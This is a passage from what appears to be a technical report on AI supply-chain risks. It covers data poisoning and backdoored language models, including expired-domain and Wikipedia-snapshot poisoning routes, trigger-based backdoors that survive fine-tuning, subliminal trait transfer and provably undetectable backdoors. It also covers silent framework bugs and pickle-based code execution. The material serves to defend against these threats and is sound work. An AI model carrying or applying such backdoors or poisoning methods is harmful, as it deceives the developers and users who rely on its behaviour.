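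Copies of two datasets withdrawn earlier, in June 2019, remained available. DukeMTMC consisted of surveillance video of people on Duke University's campus, none of whom had consented. The university's researchers took it down after a newspaper investigation, but *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that copies and altered versions were still freely available. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of photographs of faces, but a group at Imperial College London went on offering a cleaned version and face-recognition models trained on it. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), a study of what such datasets mean for the people in them, used that version because the researchers wanted a realistic model to test.

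*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites a study by Peng and colleagues which found that published papers had used withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in the months after their removal. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls these "zombie datasets" and warns that they also persist inside other datasets. Developers may not know about the problem, because three of the six prominent withdrawals that *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* discusses came without explanation.

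Use of a shared dataset may eventually decline. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. But the later search used Google to look for the dataset's name, so it would have missed private projects and any that used the photographs under another name.

### Data poisoning

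Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change what a model learns. In the simplest case, someone changes the labels. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a data collector who labels fighter jets as passenger jets, so that a model trained on the pictures makes the same mistake. A reviewer might notice the wrong labels, but researchers have also made models fail by altering pictures so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, while leaving every label correct.

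An attacker may prefer a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of letters in a text or a pattern of noise in a recording. A backdoored model does well on ordinary tests because they do not contain the trigger.

The attacker first has to get the examples into somebody's training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two weaknesses in how developers collect data from the web. One affects datasets that, like LAION-5B, list web addresses instead of storing files. The curator checks what is at an address on one day, and a developer downloads whatever is there months or years later. If the domain name expires in the meantime, anyone who registers it can decide what the developer receives. The list has not changed, so checking its version would not reveal the substitution.

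The other weakness affects datasets made from snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers usually reverse a malicious edit soon, but a snapshot taken before they do will preserve it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker might be able to manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical large dataset for training language models.

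A curator can protect a list of web addresses by publishing a hash of the file at each one, so that developers can discard any download that does not match. LAION calculated these hashes after the study by Carlini and colleagues, and later used them to find the illegal images. However, harmless changes, such as a website shrinking a picture, also change the hash, so developers lose some good data. A hash also shows only that a file is the same as when the curator calculated the hash. LAION compiled its list from web data up to September 2022 and calculated the hashes in early 2023, so they do not protect against changes made in between.

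### How many poisoned documents are enough

Until recently, researchers usually measured poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so an attacker who needed to poison even 0.1% of it would have to plant a very large amount of text. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

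Researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

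Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect using perplexity, which indicates how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means each token was about as unpredictable as a random choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by over 200 in every size of model, but 100 documents were too few for the attack to succeed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens.

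| Model size (weights) | Training data (tokens, approximate) | Share of the data in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls by a factor of more than 20 from the first row to the last, but the attack worked about equally well. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents. One plausible reason is that the trigger occurs nowhere else in the data, so extra clean text does little to change what the model has learned about it. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which may offset the dilution.

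The researchers also tested a less crude behaviour. They continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, so that it switched from English to German after the trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

The result also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to the transcription company's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-following model from Meta, to obey harmful requests only when they came with the trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. A company that mixes one untrustworthy contractor's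 transcripts with many good ones should not assume that the good ones will prevent an attack.

These experiments do not amount to a complete attack on a commercial model. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether an attacker could get them past a developer's filters. They also did not give the models poisoned from the start the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which might have weakened the backdoor. The largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the biggest commercial models. Producing gibberish and switching language are also simple behaviours, and a more complicated one, such as misusing a tool in particular circumstances, may need more examples. The evidence is strong that percentages are misleading for simple backdoors in models of these sizes, but 250 documents is not a general constant.

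### Why backdoors can survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor from a base model, because it only corrects errors that the model makes on the new examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the training loss does not include the errors that the trigger would cause. The weights behind the backdoor may still change, but only as a side effect of learning something else.

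Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets*, one of the first studies of backdoors in neural networks, that a backdoor can persist after part of a network is retrained for a new task. They trained a network to recognise American traffic signs, with a backdoor that made it misread signs bearing a small sticker. To reuse it for Swedish signs, they kept the layers that pick out visual features and retrained the final layers, which assign each sign to a category, on clean Swedish photographs. The new network read ordinary Swedish signs well, but its accuracy dropped considerably when the sticker was present. The layers they had kept still responded to the sticker and passed that response to the new final layers along with the useful features.

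That experiment left much of the old network untouched, whereas developers now often adjust every weight. Lohn describes later work on language models in which backdoors survived retraining on new data. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps to see how long its language-switching backdoor would last. The backdoor slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had originally mixed in the poisoned examples, although all the versions had worked almost perfectly at first. One version weakened faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, they did not claim to know why.

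Souly and colleagues describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive the training that turns a model into an assistant as inconclusive. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues suggested that backdoors producing gibberish do survive, but it used models of up to 7 billion weights, and its larger models had less training data than is usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues found in the same year that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had added those backdoors after the initial training. Developers therefore have no basis for assuming that a given amount of clean fine-tuning will remove a backdoor, especially since they would need to know the trigger to check.

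### Traits that pass through generated data

An inspector could in principle find what is wrong with a poisoned example, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model can also pick up a trait from examples that look innocent. The researchers gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that did not fit the format or might refer to the trait, then fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model also became fond of owls. The same happened with harmful tendencies, and when the data was computer code or written reasoning.

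The effect depended on the two models having the same origin. When the researchers used a different base model for the second one, the trait generally did not pass. They also proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose that the two models, the teacher and the student, begin with the same weights, and that giving the teacher its trait changes them by a small amount *t*. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. Let *J* be the table of slopes that shows how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately *Jt*. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

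*s* = *η* × average of *J*ᵀ*Jt*,

where *η* is the size of the step. To see whether *s* and *t* point the same way, multiply their corresponding entries and add up the results:

*s* · *t* = *η* × average of ‖*Jt*‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. Suppose *t* was one small training step in the direction that most quickly reduced some measure of error, such as how far the teacher was from preferring owls. The student's step will then reduce that measure too, or at least not increase it. The argument fails if the student started from different weights, because its table of slopes would differ from the teacher's.

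The theorem covers one very small training step, while real training takes thousands. The experiments show that the effect is still large enough to matter, at least for some traits and some models. The risk is greatest within one family of models, and developers often stay within one family when they distil a model or generate training text with it. If the transcription company used an earlier fine-tuned version of its language model to write practice summaries for a new one, the new model could pick up the old one's habits even if the company read every summary and found nothing wrong.

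### Undoing an upstream constraint

Upstream developers also pass on deliberate choices, which can be a problem for a customer with different aims. For instance, the maker of a language model may have trained it to treat men and women alike, while the transcription company needs summaries that reflect sex because some diagnoses depend on it. Hopkins and colleagues studied whether a downstream developer can reverse such a choice, and what drawbacks doing so has.

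In their theory, the upstream model calculates a set of features from its input and adds them up using weights **w**. Fine-tuning keeps the features but replaces **w** with new weights **r**. The upstream developer has made the output almost independent of one attribute, which leaves a small remaining dependence *ε*ₚ. After fine-tuning, the dependence on that attribute is *ε*ᵥ. The downstream developer wants the output to be independent of a second attribute, and *η*ᵥ is the dependence on it that remains. The theorem says that

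*C*₅ × *ε*ᵥ/*ε*ₚ ≤ ‖**r**‖ ≤ *C*₆ × *η*ᵥ.

The developer has to make *ε*ᵥ much larger than *ε*ₚ to undo the upstream constraint, which requires large weights **r**. But the right-hand side limits how large the weights can be if *η*ᵥ is to stay small. The developer can therefore reverse the upstream choice but may have to give up some of its own aim or some accuracy. Since *C*₅ and *C*₆ depend on the weights and features, the formula shows a tension but not its severity in a particular model.

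Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds in Waterbirds, a dataset that shows both kinds against backgrounds of land or water. Water birds appear on water more often than land birds do, so a model may learn to rely on the background. In the experiment, the background stands in for a sensitive attribute such as race. The researchers trained base models to reduce both their errors and a penalty for unfairness, and varied the penalty's weight from 0 to 25.6. They then fine-tuned each base model on other photographs with a second penalty, whose weight they varied in the same way.

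They used three definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give a positive answer equally often for both backgrounds. Equal false positive rates require it to be wrong equally often about birds that should get a negative answer. Equalised odds also require it to recognise positive cases equally often. The definition could differ between the base model and the fine-tuned model.

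A stronger upstream penalty left the downstream developer with worse models to choose from. For a given level of fairness, the most accurate of these was less accurate than one built from an unconstrained base. The upstream developer's definition of fairness affected the results more than the downstream developer's did, and results did not consistently improve when both developers used the same definition.

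The fine-tuning in the experiment changed only the final layer, as in the theory, so the downstream developer could not change the features it was given. A developer that could adjust every weight might be less affected. The result is therefore most relevant to developers who fine-tune a small part of a model, whether to save money or because the provider allows nothing more. Hopkins and colleagues stress that they used fairness as an example and do not regard it as the problem. They expect any upstream decision, including doing nothing about fairness, to restrict downstream developers in some way.

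### Detecting backdoors

A buyer who suspects a backdoor can try likely triggers, but there are too many possible triggers to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, and testing a million every second would take about four years. A close guess may not be enough either, since phrases that resembled the trigger seldom set off the hidden behaviour in the experiments on Pythia and Llama.

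Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Their two results each rely on an assumption from cryptography. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, such as the length of a secret key.

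The first construction concerns buyers who can only send inputs and read the outputs. It assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature without the secret key, an assumption that almost all secure communication on the internet already depends on. A dishonest trainer can then add a backdoor to any classifier that responds only to inputs carrying a valid signature. Finding even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree would be as hard as forging a signature. However, a buyer who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, so the construction does not ensure that the backdoor stays hidden from them.

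The second result covers buyers who have the weights and even the training data, but it applies to a narrower range of models. In a method called random Fourier features, the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and fits only the last layer. A dishonest trainer can draw the first layer from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. To tell the two distributions apart, an inspector would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, because an efficient solution would also solve problems about high-dimensional grids of points for which decades of research have found no efficient method, even for quantum computers. Under a different assumption, the proof extends to a simple network with one hidden layer, but not to today's large language models.

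In both results, the trainer controls how the model is made. An attacker who can only slip documents into someone else's training data has much less control, and the resulting backdoor may leave traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for two such traces. A poisoned language model tends to memorise its poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts it to reproduce fragments of its training data. The scanner then tests these fragments as possible triggers and looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal values and outputs. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of model, and it requires no prior information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

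The scanner works best when the trigger always produces much the same output. It is less suited to backdoors with varied effects, such as making a model write subtly insecure code. It also needs access to the model's files, so the transcription company could scan an open-weight language model but not its hosted speech service.

A developer that trains its own model can also inspect the data before training. Souly and colleagues argue that this gives defenders an advantage, because attackers must choose the poisoned examples before defenders examine them. But they also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) that shows the limits of filtering, in which a model learned a secret response to a prompt although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in its training text.

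## How do framework errors change results without a warning?

A developer with clean data and a sound model can still get wrong results if the software that trains or runs the model contains a mistake. Many such mistakes stop the program or produce an error message, so somebody soon fixes them. With a silent bug, the program finishes normally and without an error message, but the result is wrong. The term usually refers to accidents, though an attacker can cause such errors deliberately by changing a library's code.

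Silent bugs are especially hard to notice in machine learning because nobody knows in advance exactly what a model should output, and even a well-made model makes errors. A developer who sees poor results will usually suspect the data, the settings or their own code before the framework.

### Silent bugs in Keras and TensorFlow

Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, looked for silent bugs in Keras, the interface through which many developers use TensorFlow. They collected 1,168 closed GitHub reports labelled as Keras bugs. Three reviewers read every report and kept the 77 bugs that TensorFlow's developers had accepted and fixed, that other people could reproduce, and that did not stop the program.

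| Type of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | The average loss was wrong when the last batch was smaller than the others |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 | A user set the learning rate to zero, and the weights kept changing |
| Wrong displayed message | 15 | A progress bar filled the screen with hundreds of thousands of equals signs |
| Wrong saving or reloading | 10 | A model's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after reloading |
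| Wrong shape | 6 | Keras gave the wrong dimensions for a layer's output |
| Slower running or higher memory use | 4 | Each repeated evaluation used more memory |
| Wrong structure | 3 | Extra copies of a layer appeared in a model |

The reviewers also rated how much damage each bug did. Thirteen of the calculation bugs and six of the saving bugs received the highest rating, meaning the model's results were completely different from what they should have been.

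Users found these bugs by checking things that most people take for granted. The person who reported the saving bug had tested a model, saved it, reloaded it and immediately tested it again. Someone who skipped the last test would have deployed a model that did no better than guessing. The person who reported the learning-rate bug had printed a weight after every step.

In a survey of 103 developers, 72.8% considered silent bugs more of a problem than bugs that cause crashes or error messages. For each type of silent bug, about half of the developers or fewer remembered encountering it, and one said they might not have noticed a wrong setting if the model had still trained acceptably. Developers could report only the bugs they had noticed, and someone had noticed each of the 77 bugs, so the study cannot show how many others went unnoticed.

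### Compilers and serving libraries

Newer studies have found the same problem in software that makes models run faster. A model compiler, for example, replaces a model's operations with quicker ones that should give the same answer. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports in the year to April 2025. Of these, 57 were about compiled models that gave wrong outputs without raising an error, almost as many as were about compiler crashes. One such bug stopped OLMo, a large language model, from training properly.

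The researchers then examined 116 confirmed cases over two years. In one, a small model was meant to return the next number from a list each time it ran, so it should have produced 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. The compiled version produced 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler had stored a version of the calculation to save time and kept using it after it was out of date. A developer who ran the model four times would have found nothing wrong. Most automatic testing tools for compilers run each test model only once. Li and colleagues tried five testing tools, which together found just 33.8% of the bugs in their benchmark.

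Serving libraries seem to have a smaller share of silent bugs, but that may be because people are less likely to notice and report silent ones. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs from five such libraries. About 65% caused crashes and 13% caused unexpected output. In 102 cases the generated text was wrong. It was garbled in 37, meaningless in 20, full of repetition in 13, and much too long or too short in 15. In the other 17, it changed with the machine or the optimisation method even though the user had turned off all randomness. A reader would notice most of these faults at once. If a serving bug made the transcription tool leave one medicine out of a fluent summary, the doctor might never notice or report it.

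### The gradient-accumulation error

The first bug in the table above is a mistake in averaging. If a batch of two examples had a mean loss of 10 and a final batch of one example had a loss of 9, Keras reported (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5 instead of the mean over all three examples, (20 + 9)/3 ≈ 9.67. This bug affected only the displayed loss, but a similar mistake in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for training and running models, affected the training itself until October 2024.

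During training, a program usually processes a batch of examples before it adjusts the weights. A large batch may not fit in the graphics chip's memory, so developers use gradient accumulation. The program splits the batch into smaller ones and calculates a gradient for each, which measures how the loss would change with each weight. It then adds the gradients together and adjusts the weights once. In an example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, four batches of 8 replace one batch of 32. The result should be the same apart from rounding.

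Suppose there are two small batches. One has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4, and the other has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2. The correct mean is

(10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / (10 + 90) = 220/100 = 2.2.

Transformers calculated the mean for each batch and then averaged the two means:

(4 + 2)/2 = 3.0.

The correct calculation gives every token a weight of 1/100. The faulty one gives each token in the short batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long batch a weight of 1/180, so a token in the short batch has nine times as much influence. Because the program calculates the gradients from this loss, the model learns too much from short texts. If the transcription company had fine-tuned its model this way, brief follow-up visits could have affected the summaries more than long consultations did.

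Nothing in this calculation could cause a crash. A loss of 3.0 is as plausible as 2.2, and the loss still falls as the model learns. When all the batches have the same number of tokens, the two methods agree exactly, so a test with texts of equal length would not have revealed the problem. Each piece of code also worked correctly on its own. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that every model came with a default loss function that returned the mean for one batch. The training program relied on this function, and the error arose only when the means were combined.

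People found the error by comparing two runs that should have matched. A developer named Zhaofeng had noticed it in 2021, but the faulty calculation remained in common use until Benjamin Marie rediscovered the error three years later. *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post by Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, describes a test that followed. The company's developers trained with batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and adjusted the number of accumulation steps so that each update used 16 examples. Runs with more accumulation steps had higher loss.

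Adding the gradients with more digits made no difference, although a popular theory was that rounding caused the error. When the developers removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, which showed that the division was at fault. The corrected code adds up the loss for every token in all the small batches and divides once by the total number of tokens.

Unsloth also gives a proof that the faulty method always produces a higher loss than the correct one, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of its length. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can also be too low. If the two mean losses in the example above were swapped, the correct answer would be 3.8 and the faulty one would still be 3.0.

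Its effect on finished models is less clear. Unsloth compared the weights from different runs and found that their distance from the full-batch result grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of steps increased. It attributed 0.0068 to rounding. These figures measure differences in the weights and don't establish whether the models became noticeably worse at anything. Hugging Face had a fix within a day of the report. Installing it corrected later training but did not change models that had already been trained.

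### Why the same model can give different answers

Results can also differ when no code is wrong. Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can change the answer. With about 16 digits, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

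A language model adds up thousands of products to calculate each of its intermediate values. To save time, the software splits a long sum into blocks, adds up each block, and combines the results. Different chips and libraries use different blocks, so the same weights and input can give slightly different values on two machines, with neither set more correct than the other.

At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the token with the highest score. If the two best tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences in models' responses after changes to the batch size, the number of graphics chips or the chip version. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate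 steps, were especially sensitive to these changes.

Customers of a hosted model often get different answers even when they send the same request to the same service at zero temperature. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip and got results that were identical down to the last bit. This is evidence against the common belief that answers differ because the chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order.

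The main cause turned out to be variation in the number of requests a server handles at once. A server processes several requests together as a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software splits its sums. The order of addition in one customer's calculation therefore depends on how busy the server is. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes the lab's conclusion that servers running on ordinary processors, not just graphics chips, have the same problem.

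Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, repeating one request at zero temperature produced 80 different answers before the change and one after it. The first number would vary with the request and the load, but the drop to one is strong evidence for the lab's explanation. The developers of SGLang, a serving library, have since built a deterministic mode on this work. Without such a mode, the transcription company might be unable to reproduce a bad summary that a clinic received at a busy time of day.

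A related problem occurs in training. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, cite a 2020 study by Pham and colleagues in which identical training runs with the same random seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. The study predates most of today's large language models, so the figure may not apply to them. But variation this large means that a developer who sees accuracy fall by one point after updating a library cannot conclude from a single run that the update caused it.

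### Mismatches between correct components

Two components can each work as intended and still give wrong results together. For example, suppose a program shrinks a row of four pixels, with brightnesses of 0, 100, 0 and 100, to two. One library averages neighbouring pixels and gets 50 and 50. Another keeps every second pixel and gets 0 and 0. Both are legitimate ways to shrink an image, but a model trained with the first library and run with the second will receive black pixels where it learned from grey ones.

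Text goes through similar steps before it reaches a language model. The tokeniser gives each token a number, and the model's weights work properly only with the numbering used in training. A different tokeniser still produces valid numbers, so the model runs, but on garbled input. Liu and colleagues found 12 bugs of this general kind, including one in the serving library Llama.cpp that split words such as "china" incorrectly.

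Conversations also need a prompt template, which adds markers to show who is speaking and where each reply ends. Wen and colleagues at Amazon checked how three frameworks trained five newly released models. In 12 cases, the text or the parts selected for training differed from what the model's publisher had specified, and 11 of these errors occurred without a warning. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the framework left the marker at the end of each reply out of the loss calculation. The model learned from the rest of the reply as usual, and the loss fell, but it received no training in when to stop.

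Number formats cause mismatches too. To save memory, developers often store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the numbers bfloat16 can represent are about 0.0001 apart. If a training step adds 0.000005 to a weight of 0.02, the result rounds back to 0.02. In one of the Amazon tests, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same for this reason, while the loss looked normal.

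In one particularly bad case, the code that loaded the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of some of its weight tables. The tables were square, so their dimensions did not change and no check failed. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, and the run passed the tests for stable training. A developer who did not know what the starting loss should be could have mistaken the fall for normal progress.

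These faults often start in a library that the developer did not choose. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, and traced 27 of the 61 to the frameworks' own dependencies. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which half of the dependency bugs showed up in a different library from the one that introduced them. Liu and colleagues attributed 98 of the bugs they studied to incompatible versions. Pinning library versions keeps the same combination in place even if it is faulty.

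The Amazon figures probably overstate how often developers encounter such problems with older models. The researchers chose new models to test, and 28 of the 61 problems involved features specific to a particular model. Still, at least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that looked healthy throughout.

### Finding the faulty layer

A developer can locate many silent faults by running the same input through a trusted implementation and comparing the two at every stage. The transcription company could start with whatever should match exactly, such as the text after the template adds its markers, the token numbers, and the loaded weights. If these agree, it can compare the outputs of the model's layers. It can then look for the fault at the first stage where the difference is too large for rounding to explain.

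Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, automated the second part of this for training that runs on many graphics chips. Their trusted implementation is a version of the same program that runs on one chip. In one real case, the loss curves of the correct and faulty programs took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3%. TTrace needs only one step. It gives both programs the same weights and data, and records what goes into and comes out of each layer. If *A* is a table of values from the trusted program and *B* is the matching table from the other, it calculates

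‖*A* − *B*‖ / ‖*A*‖,

which is the size of the difference relative to the correct values.

Rounding makes this number greater than zero even when both programs are correct, and the effect can grow from layer to layer. To estimate this effect, TTrace runs the trusted program again with its inputs changed by about the size of a rounding error. Suppose this second run differs from the first by 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4% at three successive layers, while the program under test differs by 0.2%, 12% and 15%. The fault is probably in the second layer. The third may be correct but have received bad input, so TTrace then gives each layer the same input in both programs. If only the second layer still differs, the developer knows which code to read. TTrace detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework.

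No threshold perfectly separates rounding error from bugs. Amazon's Plumbline system fails a layer if its error is more than four times the estimated noise. Runs with no known defect reached 3.44 times the noise, and the lowest ratio among defective runs that failed was 4.35. The rule worked, but a bug that caused slightly less error could have passed.

The same approach works for serving libraries. *Ekka* (2026) uses AI agents to match corresponding parts of two libraries and compare their intermediate values, for about $30 a case. It found four new bugs in vLLM and SGLang.

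All these methods need a trusted implementation that does not share the fault. Wen and colleagues cite a search that found 31 silent bugs, 30 of which did not show up when researchers compared results from a CPU and a GPU. They could not judge any layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the five new models, because no suitable independent implementation existed yet. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that the right result depends on the operation, the input and the context, so no general test for correctness is available as a substitute.

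A developer without a trusted implementation can sometimes use past runs instead. *torchtest2* (2026) describes TrainCheck, a tool that infers rules from training programs known to work and checks new runs against them. It caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. But a new kind of model may legitimately break the old rules, or fail in a way they do not cover.

Comparison also fails when the fault does not repeat. Damaged hardware may corrupt one calculation in millions, and two requests may interfere with each other only if they arrive at almost the same moment. When the developer runs the input again, both versions may agree. Customers of a hosted model cannot compare its layers even when a fault does repeat. When faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025, customers could collect bad answers, but only Anthropic could trace them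 to a cause.

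## How can loading a model or package let an attacker in?

Installing a package or loading a model often means running somebody else's code, which can do harm before the component outputs anything. That code usually has the same permissions as the program that loaded it. On the transcription company's servers, it could read patients' recordings, database passwords and the access key for the speech service.

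### Model files that contain instructions

Python, the language of most machine learning software, has a standard module called pickle for saving objects to a file and rebuilding them later. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the object, and some of these instructions make Python find a function by name and call it. This lets pickle save almost any kind of object, but it also lets whoever made the file choose which functions run on the computer that loads it. Such a function could start another program or send files over the internet.

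PyTorch has long used pickle to save weights. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, although weights are only tables of numbers and don't need instructions. If an attacker adds harmful ones, they run as soon as somebody loads the file, before the model receives any input. The weights in the same file can still be good, so the model may pass every test the developer gives it.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes similar weaknesses in other formats. Joblib, a library often used to save smaller models, relies on pickle. Keras model files can contain code, which a setting called safe mode blocks. TensorFlow can save a model's operations along with its weights, and an attacker can hide harmful operations among the legitimate ones.

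Some models come with separate code that the developer has to run. If a model has a new design, the Transformers library may not yet include the code to build it, so the publisher puts that code in Python files next to the weights. Transformers runs them only if the developer turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Developers who turn it on are trusting whoever controls the model's page, and unless they pin the version, they are also trusting any code that person uploads later. Hugging Face recommends reading the code and pinning the version, but doesn't require either.

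### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors is a file format that stores only weights. The file begins with a list of the tables it contains, giving each table's name, dimensions, number format and position. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no way to name or call a function, so an attacker cannot use it to run code the way they can with pickle.

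A safetensors file can hold backdoored weights as easily as any others. The format also doesn't affect the code that comes with a model, so a developer who turns on `trust_remote_code` can load the safest kind of weights file and still run a malicious program. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues on another route, in which a malicious configuration file causes code to run during loading even if the weights are unaltered.

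Older models also have to be converted to safetensors, and a program that converts a pickle file normally has to open it first. Many publishers have not switched. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 24 models fine-tuned from one flagged pickle model, and only four used safetensors.

### Flagged models in open-source projects

Hugging Face shows warnings from several security scanners on its model pages. To find out whether developers use flagged models anyway, Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 models that one of these scanners, Protect AI's, had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names and Hugging Face for models and applications built from them.

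| Where flagged models appeared | Number of flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models derived from them |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The researchers then studied how developers load these models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out tests, and drew a graph of each program showing how the model's name reaches the function that downloads or loads it. An algorithm searched the graphs for recurring structures. Removing those that were part of a larger one left 195 patterns.

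Some patterns pass the model's name straight to the loading function, while others pass it through a variable or another function first. Some load the model only if a condition holds, but these conditions concerned matters such as which model to load or whether the machine already had a copy. None of the recurring patterns checked who had made the model or whether the file was the expected one. Some projects may still have had such a check, because a search for common patterns would miss one that only a few developers make, each in their own way.

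For 289 of the models, Nguyen and colleagues also compared the scanner's warning with how the code loaded the model. Of the 554 relevant places in the code, 553 used a loading method open to the kind of attack in the warning. In 272 cases, developers had used a loading function with no protection against harmful pickle files, and in 261 they had turned off or left out an available protection. Separately, developers had turned on `trust_remote_code` in 48 places.

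The figure of 261 may be too high. PyTorch has a restricted loader that refuses most pickle instructions, and since early 2025 it has used this loader by default. A developer who leaves out the setting may therefore be protected, depending on their PyTorch version.

A flagged model is also not necessarily malicious, because a scanner detects potentially dangerous contents but not the publisher's intent. The flagged model with the most mentions, 976 in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. The list also includes YOLO11, a popular object-detection model, on the page of Ultralytics, the company that makes it. Excluding test models, the most used was a classifier that labels text as positive or negative, with 594 mentions in 449 repositories. Nguyen and colleagues describe how its pickle file could run code on a server, but report no case in which it did.

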